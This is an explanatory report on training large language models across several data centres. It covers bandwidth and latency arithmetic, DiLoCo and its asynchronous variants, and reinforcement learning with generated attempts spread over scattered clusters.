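Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini across multiple data centers. It grouped its TPUv4 chips into superpods of 4,096, placed one copy of the model in each, and kept the copies in step across superpods and sites. The sites were probably fairly close together. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's software spread such runs over several campuses in one region. Three of Google's sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles away. A 50-mile link adds less than half a millisecond of delay each way.

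Gemini 2.5 is weak evidence that long-distance training works, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Google split the run across several buildings. Epoch AI estimated that training took 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 2 to 20 pods of Google's TPUv5p chips could perform in 100 days. From this, it suspects that the pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all at New Albany, Ohio. By the definitions used here, that could be a single contiguous cluster.

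GPT-4.5 is the most useful case for a laboratory that rents. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute the model needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to train on several. The estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for that run is therefore a total over several clusters. The quoted remark does not specify whether those clusters were on one campus or in different states. OpenAI depended mainly on Microsoft for computing at the time, so one provider probably controlled all of them.

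Nvidia ran the clearest public test over a long distance. It first trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%, so the split job kept about 96% of the speed. Nvidia's software helped limit the slowdown by sending the gradients in small chunks while the chips were still computing.

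A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, twice what the formula gives for 1,000 km, because fibre routes are seldom straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Doubling Epoch AI's 24 milliseconds for the same reason would still leave its exchange at about 240 milliseconds, so the design would remain feasible. Whether it works at larger scale is less certain, since Nvidia used only as many GPUs as one of Llama 3's eight pods. Nvidia also published no figure for the link's bandwidth and no results for a finished model.

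Microsoft has the most ambitious working network. Its AI wide-area network, made of fibre lines reserved for AI traffic, connects its two Fairwater sites to each other and to older Microsoft clusters. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network, some new and some bought years earlier. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, described the system as a network of sites supporting one training job.

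When Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, however, the Wisconsin site was still five months from running. Microsoft had finished the first data center there by June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). A single run across the two sites has been possible for only a few months, and Microsoft has not named one. Microsoft also says the network is meant to move different kinds of work around the combined system so that fewer GPUs sit idle, which would make the link useful even if no training run used it.

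The smallest link in the table is the only one built for rent by a company other than the tech giants. In July 2026, DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced that it had connected two H200 clusters belonging to the cloud provider WhiteFiber, 52 miles (84 km) apart, at 111.2 terabits per second with a guaranteed delay of 0.9 milliseconds. The companies tested the link by comparing two GPU racks at one site with two racks at different sites. This test gives some evidence about the network but little about a long job on thousands of chips, and the announcement names no model trained across the link. DriveNets calls it the industry's first commercial deployment of its kind, which is true only if Microsoft's is excluded.

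### Renting from more than one cloud

All of these designs assume that one party controls the sites and the fibre between them. That may not hold for a laboratory that rents, even from a single provider. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, note that GPU providers often cannot fit a large request into one region and supply chips in several regions instead. They tested a different split, with some of the model's layers at each site and intermediate results passing back and forth between sites for each small slice of the batch. On 64 Huawei chips in three regions, with 3.2 terabits per second over 120 km, better scheduling cut idle time by up to 79% and shortened each step by about 9%. The test was far too small to show that the method would work for a frontier model.

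The problem is harder when the sites belong to different clouds, because neither provider has much reason to build a fast link to a competitor. According to CoreWeave, a customer who wants to connect two clouds usually hires a third company, then has to negotiate additional contracts, order circuits, set up routing, pass security checks and test performance across three separate environments. CoreWeave says this often takes months and creates new points of failure, though it sells an alternative and so has an interest in making the usual process sound slow.

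CoreWeave has announced a private fibre connection to Google Cloud as coming soon to private preview, in selected regions only. It did not say how much bandwidth a customer could buy, but it describes its backbone capacity as 400 gigabits to terabits per second. The table uses the exchange-time formula to compare that backbone capacity with the other links for a model with 2 trillion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, whose gradient is 32 terabits at two bytes per weight.

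| Link | Bandwidth | Delay there and back | Exchange time | Compared with a 5-second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business internet line | 10 gigabits per second | 100 milliseconds | 53 minutes | 640 times as long |
| CoreWeave backbone, lowest figure | 400 gigabits per second | A few milliseconds | 80 seconds | 16 times as long |
| WhiteFiber–DriveNets | 111 terabits per second | 0.9 milliseconds | 0.29 seconds | 6% |
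| Microsoft's network, stated maximum | 400 terabits per second | 11 milliseconds | 0.09 seconds | 2% |
| Epoch AI's ring | 6 petabits per second | 24 milliseconds | 0.03 seconds | Under 1% |

The figure for Microsoft comes from Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business. He said in 2025 that the network supported up to 400 terabits. The calculation assumes that one pair of sites could use all of it.

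Turning the formula around gives the bandwidth a laboratory would need to ask for:

*bandwidth needed = gradient size ÷ (time allowed − distance delay)*

The two sites have 250 milliseconds to complete the exchange if it is to take no more than 5% of a five-second step. With 11 milliseconds of delay, the 2-trillion-weight model needs about 134 terabits per second. That is more than 300 times CoreWeave's lowest figure, and even a product offering a few terabits per second would fall far short. Such a product is useful for moving data sets and checkpoints between clouds and for running separate jobs in each. Periodic Labs, a CoreWeave customer, runs large jobs on CoreWeave and on other providers, but it does not claim that any one job spans both.

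Data charges could also be significant. The 2-trillion-weight gradient is 4 terabytes, so a million steps would send 4 exabytes in each direction. At an illustrative price of one cent per gigabyte, that would cost $40 million each way. CoreWeave advertises no charge for data leaving its network, but the other provider might charge for it.

The network equipment inside a cluster doesn't help much over these distances. Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScaleAcross* that the protocol many clusters use to move data directly between GPUs' memories works well inside a building but does not naturally extend over wide-area links. Losing even a small fraction of the data can stall the transfer and, with it, the whole training job.

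A large enough tenant can get its cloud providers to adopt the same technology. OpenAI developed a network protocol called MRC with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it now runs at both Oracle's Abilene site and Microsoft's Fairwater sites, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA*. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around a broken one within microseconds. But it works inside each cluster, and the announcement doesn't describe any fibre between Oracle's site and Microsoft's. Abilene is about 1,400 km from Microsoft's Atlanta site in a straight line, so the delay would be tolerable if someone built the link.

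Anthropic would also have to train on different chips at different sites. To join New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e with the 293,000 at Lake Mariner, it could divide the batch 74 to 26 so that both sites finished at about the same time. It would still need two versions of its training software that produce the same gradients from the same model, even though the chips use different compilers and round slightly differently. An error in one version would affect the weights at both sites after every update.

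A run that uses clusters from two providers also needs both rental contracts to cover the same weeks, so a late delivery at one site delays the run or shrinks it. If one provider takes its site down for maintenance, the chips at the other stop as well, unless the software is fault-tolerant.

### Why companies still build single campuses

Epoch AI concludes from its own 23-site design that companies will prefer one large campus when they can get one. Long links add points of failure and complicate checkpoints and scheduling. If, for illustration, each of the 23 sites were fully available 99% of the time and the run needed all of them, it could proceed only 0.99^23, or about 79%, of the time. Cables that cross several states also need permits from each state.

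A single campus is also a safer choice if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as some that need too much communication to work across them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the companies' push for giant data centers, despite the difficulty of finding power for them, as a sign that spreading out a run still makes it considerably less efficient.

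The argument for several sites is mostly about electricity. The largest block of spare capacity that Epoch AI found at one existing gas plant was about 800 MW. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a customer that might default. Microsoft says it put the second Fairwater site so far from Wisconsin because of land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said nobody else had yet reached a scale that made training across regions necessary.

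Most recent building still aims to make each site larger. Google's new Virgo network treats a whole campus as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, which also warns that two clusters joined by a fast link do not necessarily behave like one. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The 10 GW is planned capacity, far more than any site running in 2026 has, and it equals the power that Epoch AI spread over 23 sites.

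A lab with a good single site can often get the extra compute more simply by training for longer. Adding Lake Mariner to New Carlisle would give Anthropic 36% more compute for one run, before any losses from the link between the sites, but training at New Carlisle alone for 122 days instead of 90 would perform the same number of operations. Joining sites makes more sense when the combined system is several times larger than the best single cluster, or when a month's delay would cost more than the engineering needed to join them.

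## Training across sites that exchange updates rarely

Synchronizing several sites at every training step takes links of around a hundred terabits per second or more, which few laboratories can rent between clouds. Sites need far less bandwidth if each one trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then merges its changes with the others'. But the copies diverge between merges, so the final model may be worse than one trained the ordinary way with the same compute. Several groups have reported results close to ordinary training, and a few slightly better, but on models far smaller than those at the frontier.

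### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the method that most later work builds on. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication, and the method uses two optimisers, which are rules for turning gradients into changes to the weights. A round goes like this:

1. Every site starts from the same shared weights and takes its own portion of the training data.
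2. Each site trains alone for *H* steps, usually several hundred. It uses an inner optimiser, AdamW, which is the usual choice for language models. Inside the site, this is an ordinary synchronous job.
3. Each site compares its new weights with the shared weights it started from. The difference, called the outer gradient, combines the effect of all *H* steps into one number per weight.
4. The sites average their differences. This is the only time they communicate.
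5. An outer optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights.
6. Every site replaces its own copy with the new shared weights and starts the next round.

The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, give typical settings, in which each weight moves by 70% of the average change and then by a further 90% of the latest movement. Suppose a weight starts at 1.000 and two sites move it to 1.010 and 1.030. The average change is 0.020, so in the first round the weight moves by 0.014 to 1.014, and adding 90% of that movement gives 1.0266. Plain averaging would give 1.020, but Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging trained a clearly worse model.

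The value of *H* determines how much DiLoCo differs from ordinary training. If *H* is 1 and the inner optimiser is plain gradient descent, it is the same as training on one large batch.

### How much bandwidth it saves

The total traffic between sites falls by a factor of *H*, but each merge still sends all the weights across the link at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) spreads this traffic out. It divides the model into pieces, merges each piece at a different step, and lets the sites keep training while a piece is in transit. The merged piece arrives a few steps late, which has little effect on quality if the delay is short.

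The table shows the saving for a model with 2 trillion weights at two bytes each, trained at two sites with five-second steps. The first two rows allow the exchange to take 5% of the training time and ignore the small delay from the distance between sites. The third row assumes the exchange is split into 500 equal pieces, each sent in the background during one step.

| Method | Data sent each way | How often | Bandwidth needed |
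|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 32 terabits | Every 5 seconds | 128 terabits per second |
| DiLoCo, merging every 500 steps | 32 terabits | Every 42 minutes | 256 gigabits per second |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 500 pieces | 64 gigabits | Every 5 seconds | 13 gigabits per second |

CoreWeave says the lowest capacity on its backbone is 400 gigabits per second. A lab could in principle run either version of DiLoCo over such a link, which would be far too slow for synchronous training. This calculation covers only the network, not the quality of the merged model.

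### Quality at equal compute

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 million to 400 million weights. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-weight model normally for 24,000 steps, then trained copies of it on eight workers for another 64,000 steps, merging the copies every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

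| Training method | Relative compute | Relative time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, combining gradients every step | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat the synchronous run that used the same compute and time, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. The synchronous run used batches of about 4 million tokens, which is very large for such a small model and probably so large that extra text barely improves each update. In the last row, the same compute trained a better model by taking more steps with smaller batches, but this took eight times as long. DiLoCo got about 80% of that improvement without the extra time.

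Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut the traffic twentyfold and raised perplexity by 2.9%. The final model was about as good when each worker trained on text about different subjects as when they all drew from the same mixture.

### Letting each site run at its own speed

In both versions of DiLoCo described so far, fast sites wait for slow ones before each merge. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this wait. Each site, called a learner, trains continuously and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which holds the shared weights. When a piece of the model is due for merging, the syncer does the following:

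1. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, then allows a short extra period for late ones if the network has time to spare.
2. It collects the piece from those learners and leaves out the rest.
3. It gives each learner's version a weight in the average, using the formula below.
4. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new piece back. Each learner overwrites its own version without stopping.

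*weight = tokens processed × tokens per step*

Suppose one learner takes 100 steps of 10,000 tokens each. A second learner that takes 50 steps of the same size gets half the first learner's weight. A third that takes 100 steps of 5,000 tokens gets a quarter of the first learner's weight, although it processed as many tokens as the second, because the formula gives more weight to larger batches, which produce more accurate gradients.

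The main benefit is that a failure at one site doesn't stop the others. DeepMind simulated failures on clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that a chip fails once a year on average, and measured the share of chip time spent on useful steps. In the simulation, an "elastic" job can continue on fewer chips after a brief reconfiguration.

| Design | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
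|---|---|---|---|
| One synchronous job | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One synchronous job, elastic | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, some chip would fail every 13 seconds. Llama 3's hardware was much more reliable than the simulation assumes, with one interruption per 5.8 chip-years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 870,000 chips to be interrupted as often as the simulated cluster of 150,000. A well-run elastic job on any cluster now operating would therefore lose much less than the right-hand columns suggest, and reliability alone is a weak reason for a lab to split its run today.

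DeepMind simulated failures while training real models on roughly a thousand chips, shrinking the batch whenever a failure removed part of the cluster. It found that the finished models, including mixture-of-experts models, performed comparably to normally trained ones on text and image tasks.

Other asynchronous methods have done worse. *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared DiLoCo with the asynchronous method HALoS, using a 150-million-weight model and four types of Nvidia GPU. After the same 3 billion tokens, HALoS reached a perplexity of 25.7 and DiLoCo 23.0 (lower is better). The likely cause is staleness, which arises when a slow GPU computes its changes from old weights and delivers them after faster GPUs have updated the shared copy. The GPUs were all in one data center, and the researchers slowed the connections to between 580 and 940 megabits per second to imitate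 distant regions.

Synchronous DiLoCo had its own problem in that test. The fastest GPU was idle for nearly 87% of the time, mostly because it was waiting for data to cross the network. GeoMesh, the alternative that Shin and colleagues propose, keeps the merges synchronous and shortens the waiting in two ways:

- Faster GPUs take more steps per round. If four workers share 200 steps and their speeds are in the ratio 4:2:1:1, they take 100, 50, 25 and 25, and all finish at about the same time.
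- Each worker sends only the direction of each weight's change, up or down, plus one average size for each block of weights. This takes about one bit per weight instead of 32.

GeoMesh reached a target perplexity in up to 70% less time than the methods it was tested against. This speedup matters most on slow links. Data centers connected at hundreds of gigabits per second would gain less from compressing their updates so heavily.

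### Runs over real distances

In November 2026, Core Automation reported training a model with about 32 billion weights across two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, with different GPUs at each site and a 25-gigabit link between them. In the company's own tests, the model scored about 1% lower in bits per byte than one trained in the standard way. Bits per byte measures how much information a model still needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better.

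The link's bandwidth was too low for the sites to train in step. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the model is 512 gigabits and takes about 20 seconds to send. Distance adds little to this, since light covers it in less than a tenth of a second. If the sites merged their copies every 500 five-second steps, sending a copy would take under 1% of each round, even if training stopped during the transfer.

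According to a secondhand account in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The account also reports that the sites used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training would need, and that the model did as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data center.

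Palanciyan and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They trained a 600-million-weight model on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart, using Nvidia H100s at Snellius and AMD chips at LUMI and Frontier. After 20,000 steps the model's perplexity was 34.7, against 28.2 for a run at one site with the same number of tokens and steps. A run using only two of the sites did worse still, at 37.5, and took 19 hours 48 minutes instead of 5 hours 41 minutes. The three-site figure may understate the loss from training across sites, because LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway through and Snellius finished the run alone.

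Batch size is one likely reason that merging helped in 2023 but hurt in the 2026 test. The single-site run in 2026 used a batch of 96 text sequences, while the synchronous baseline in 2023 used 4,096. Small batches train small models efficiently, so the distributed run in 2026 was compared with a stronger baseline. Raising the learning rate improved the single-site result further, to 24.5.

In the supercomputer test, exchanging weights and saving checkpoints took about 110 seconds per round, regardless of how many steps the sites took in between. This overhead took up 32% of the time when the sites merged every 100 steps and 3% when they merged every 2,000. Longer rounds therefore waste less time but let the copies drift further apart. The researchers took these measurements with two jobs on LUMI, not across the Atlantic.

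*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Pluralis Research that trains over the public internet. The paper reports a 40-day run of an 8.6-billion-weight model on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. No machine held the whole model. The system split the layers into seven stages, and several machines held a copy of each stage. The stages exchanged data over the internet, compressed about a hundredfold. Copies of the same stage trained separately and occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background.

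Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of pooled computing as a central H100 cluster would, and the model's loss stayed close to that of a central run.

| Test | Model size (weights) | Sites | Connection | Quality against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Automation | 32 billion | 2, about 14,500 km apart | 25 gigabits per second | About 1% fewer bits per byte |
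| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 regions of the US | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Matched on benchmarks |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 3, up to 7,400 km apart | Delays of 3 to 347 milliseconds to the coordinator | Perplexity 23% higher |
| Agora | 8.6 billion | 330 machines | Hundreds of megabits per second | Slightly worse |

The perplexity gap in the third row looks larger than the first row's 1% partly because perplexity is an exponential of the training loss, while bits per byte is proportional to it. Measured by loss, the three-site supercomputer run was about 6% worse than its baseline, and DiLoCo's advantage in the 2023 experiment was about 0.7%, close to what Core Automation reported.

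### How far these runs are from the frontier

The rule of six operations per weight per token converts these runs to training compute. Agora processed 500 billion tokens, so its run took

6 × 8.6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

For Core Automation, the table assumes 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb also used in GeoMesh's tests. The last column shows Llama 3 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP divided by each run's total FLOP.

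| Run | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times larger Llama 3 405B was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo's main experiment, 2023 | 270 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 160,000 |
| Agora, 2026 | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1,500 |
| Core Automation, 2026 | 640 billion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 310 |

The last row could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Llama 3 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per weight, and using that ratio would double Core Automation's total.

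Llama 3 is also an old model to compare against. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Gemini 2.5 is 2,000 to 20,000 times Agora's total, and 100,000 H100s running for 90 days would supply about 10,000 times as much. Comparing the number of weights understates the gap, because larger models also train on many more tokens. Llama 3 405B had 47 times as many weights as Agora's model but took about 1,500 times the compute.

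### Whether the methods will work at full size

The best argument that results from small models will hold at frontier scale is that merging seems to get easier as models grow. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, eight workers improved on one worker by 4.3% for a 60-million-weight model and by about 7.5% for models of 150 million and 400 million. Douillard and colleagues suggest that larger models interfere with each other less when their weights are averaged. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo, formulas that predict a model's quality from its size and training data, and reached an optimistic conclusion. But a formula fitted to small models can still fail on one thousands of times larger, and the improvement in the 2023 tests levelled off between 150 million and 400 million weights.

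Adding sites can improve a model very little. Douillard and colleagues trained for the same number of steps per worker with eight workers and with 64, so the larger run used eight times as much compute. Perplexity fell only from 15.02 with eight workers to 14.96 with 64. On that evidence, an analyst cannot assume that separate sites will train as good a model as one cluster with the same total FLOP. Two or four large sites are much more likely to come close than dozens of small ones.

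Each site would also need enough chips to hold a full copy of the model and train it at a reasonable speed, unless the run splits the model between sites, as Agora did. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers, but that training across several small data centers might be possible.

Looser timing lets a laboratory rent different chips at different sites. A site can also join late or leave early without ending the run, so the rental contracts need not cover exactly the same weeks. In the supercomputer test, sites left four times in 23.8 hours. The system reassigned their unfinished data, 1.2% of the total, to other sites, and no data was lost or trained on twice.

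These features need software that most training systems don't have. Palanciyan and colleagues built a system that lends out blocks of data and reclaims them when a site disappears. They also had to balance the work by hand. When the sites got equal shares, the H100 site finished early and sat idle for 75% of each training phase. Giving it more text per step cut this to 8%. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn that combining updates from chips that use different number formats can introduce errors that nobody notices at the time. They tested their own system on models of up to about a billion weights, and consider mixed hardware and unreliable links unsolved problems at larger scale.

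How much compute a laboratory could waste and still gain from training across sites depends on how its chips are distributed. Anthropic's New Carlisle and Lake Mariner sites together have about 1.11 million H100e, of which New Carlisle has 818,000. A joint run would beat a run of the same length at New Carlisle alone only if idle time and poorer learning together wasted less than about 26% of the combined compute. With two equal sites, the limit would be 50%.

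## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data on scattered capacity

DiLoCo and related methods spread a model's weight updates over several sites. But much of the computing behind a current model goes to generating text for it to learn from, and the chips that do this don't need a fast link to other sites. Epoch AI therefore called its 10 GW design a worst case, because it assumed that the whole run was pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns to predict text. In practice, much of the compute would go to generating text.

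### Two kinds of generated text

After pretraining, laboratories train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares attempts at the same problem. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used 256 mathematics and programming problems per step, with 16 attempts at each.

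A correct attempt scored 1 and a wrong one 0, apart from a penalty for missing a target length. If four of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the differences from the average are zero and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. The team kept generating attempts until it had a full batch with useful differences, which added to the work outside the training cluster.

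Each attempt is independent, so a group of chips with enough memory to run one copy of the model can work without exchanging data with other groups.

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to train on, and generating it is ordinary model serving. A trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 32 terabits, as much data as a single gradient exchange for the 2-trillion-weight model in the earlier examples. A lab can generate this text months ahead on almost any chips, including spot machines.

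### How an asynchronous system works

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the same chips take turns generating attempts and updating weights, and everyone waits for the slowest attempt. An asynchronous system gives the two jobs to separate groups of chips, which work at the same time:

1. The trainer, a cluster that holds and updates the weights, publishes a new version of the model.
2. Each generating site downloads that version and loads it.
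3. The site takes a set of problems, generates attempts and scores them, for example by running tests on the code.
4. The site sends the attempts and scores to the trainer. In INTELLECT-2, a step's 4,096 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each would come to about half a gigabyte at most, against 62 gigabytes for the weights.
5. The trainer collects a full batch, updates the weights and publishes the next version. Meanwhile, the sites continue generating attempts with the version they have.

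Only the fifth step needs a synchronous cluster, and the trainer doesn't need many of the chips. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as many FLOP to generate attempts as to train on them, so more than 80% of its reinforcement learning compute was outside the trainer.

### How much data the sites exchange

One trillion weights at one byte each are 8 terabits, which take 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Two sites training the 2-trillion-weight model synchronously would need more than a thousand times that bandwidth.

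Real transfers can be much slower. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 87.5 minutes to move a full trillion-weight model between two AWS regions. The transfer used cloud storage rather than a dedicated link and ran at an effective speed of about 3 gigabits per second, if each weight took two bytes. Inside a fast network, the same job can take about 20 seconds, a figure that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) attributes to the developer of Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model.

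The sites can avoid most of this traffic by sending only the weights that changed. Each reinforcement learning step moves a weight by a tiny amount, usually too little to change its stored value in the 16-bit format most systems use. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in that format are about 0.00006 apart, so if each step moves a weight by a millionth, the stored value changes about once in 60 steps. Jiang and colleagues measured six open models and found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values changed per step.

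The table uses a slightly higher figure from Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*, which cites measurements by the cloud company Fireworks AI. The average change was 20.3 GiB, or 1.98% of a full copy of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight.

| Link speed | Full copy (8 terabits) | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gigabits per second | 44 minutes | 58 seconds |
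| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 2 seconds |

These times don't include finding, packing and applying the changes. In tests where 3% to 5% of the values changed, Jiang and colleagues' complete system was 12 to 40 times faster than sending a full copy. Each set of changes applies only to the exact version it was computed from, so a site that misses an update has to catch up before it can continue, and a single wrong bit would persist into later versions.

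### How old the weights can be

The attempts that reach the trainer come from an earlier version of the model. The lag is roughly

*lag in steps = (time to send weights + time to collect a batch) ÷ time per training step*

In INTELLECT-2's main run, sending the weights took 14 minutes on average, collecting a batch took another 29, and a training step took about 21. The lag was therefore about two steps, as the team had planned. Before the run, the team tested lags of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-weight model and found that learning kept pace with a synchronous run.

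Much longer lags do harm training. *GAC* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO lost substantial accuracy at a lag of 16 steps and collapsed at 32. Its proposed correction scored 53.7% on average at 16 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 53.8% for synchronous training, and remained stable at 32.

The age of the weights matters because the trainer learns from choices that the current model might not make. A standard correction multiplies each attempt's influence by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. Small differences multiply over a long attempt. If the current model were 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio would be 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and that attempt would dominate the update. Most fixes, including the one in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), limit the ratio in some way.

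No single number of steps is safe for every run. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) points out that the mismatch also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update. The meaning of "step" also varies between runs. INTELLECT-2 made eight weight updates from each batch of attempts, so its two-step lag covered 16 updates, though at a very low learning rate.

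Delay also has causes other than the network. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a model is writing an attempt from the lag while the finished attempt waits for the trainer. Discarding the oldest attempts is a crude solution because harder problems tend to need longer attempts, so the trainer would receive fewer attempts at hard problems.

For a trillion-weight model with 20-minute training steps, a lag of four steps allows 80 minutes in total, including the time to transfer the weights and generate attempts. A full copy of the weights that takes 87.5 minutes to arrive would exceed that limit by itself. A transfer 12 times faster would take about seven minutes and leave more than an hour for generating attempts.

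### Runs that spread attempts across sites

Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, trained INTELLECT-2. Contributors around the world generated the attempts on their own machines, while a trusted central cluster updated the weights. The finished model scored 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, up from 76.6 for the model it started from, and 67.8 on a programming test, up from 66.1. It did slightly worse at following instructions. The run mainly showed that the system works. The gains were small, partly because the starting model had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

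Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger run. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, and used GPUs in three regions.

| | INTELLECT-2 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of report | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| Model size (weights) | 32 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Where attempts came from | Contributed machines worldwide | Clusters in the United States and Europe |
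| Data sent per new version | 62 gigabytes, the full model | A handful of gigabytes, changes only |
| Age of the weights | Two steps | Minutes, according to Fireworks AI |

Composer 2's trainer uploaded the weight changes to shared cloud storage after every step, and each generating cluster downloaded them from there, so the clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer. They could also load new weights mid-attempt, so later tokens came from a more recent version. Parts of the system failed several times without stopping the training job.

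On Cursor's own programming benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor also pretrained the model further on code, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. Cursor does not say how many chips it used, but the run is the best public evidence that the method works on a model of this size.

Fireworks AI, which ran the generating clusters and has an interest in promoting this arrangement, says Cursor used three to four clusters and that training and customer traffic shared the same GPUs. A laboratory that can do this doesn't have to divide its fleet strictly between serving users and research. It can generate attempts on serving chips during quiet hours, though a company as short of capacity as Anthropic probably has few quiet hours.

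Scattered chips can also be of different types. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system with one central trainer and generating sites that use H100s and two other types of Nvidia GPU, connected by links of up to 10 gigabits per second. But in a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences between chips can send a token to a different part of the model, so the trainer learns from probabilities that don't match the ones the generating chips used. Cursor solved this by recording which parts of the model handled each token and making the trainer use the same ones. A laboratory that generated attempts on Trainium chips and trained on Nvidia GPUs would face the same problem.

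### The share of compute in recent models

There is little direct evidence on how much of a frontier model's compute goes to reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis said that laboratories generally spent little on it compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, said that laboratories were focused on scaling it up and were seeing major gains as a result. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also describes a shift away from scaling pretraining. None of these sources gives a measured share.

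Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article and therefore a weak source, reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on Composer 1.5, an earlier model, than was used to pretrain its base model. Even if that is right, a coding company that builds on an existing model has different priorities from a laboratory that pretrains its own.

Epoch AI considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, so old ratios are a poor guide to current ones. Reinforcement learning's share of a run's compute could plausibly be anywhere from a small part to more than half, and an estimate should test both ends of that range.

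### What counts as part of a run

Scattered chips can raise a laboratory's maximum training compute if the total includes the compute used to generate training text, because much of the fleet can do that work. If the total includes only the work that directly changes the weights, the run is limited to the clusters that can train together.

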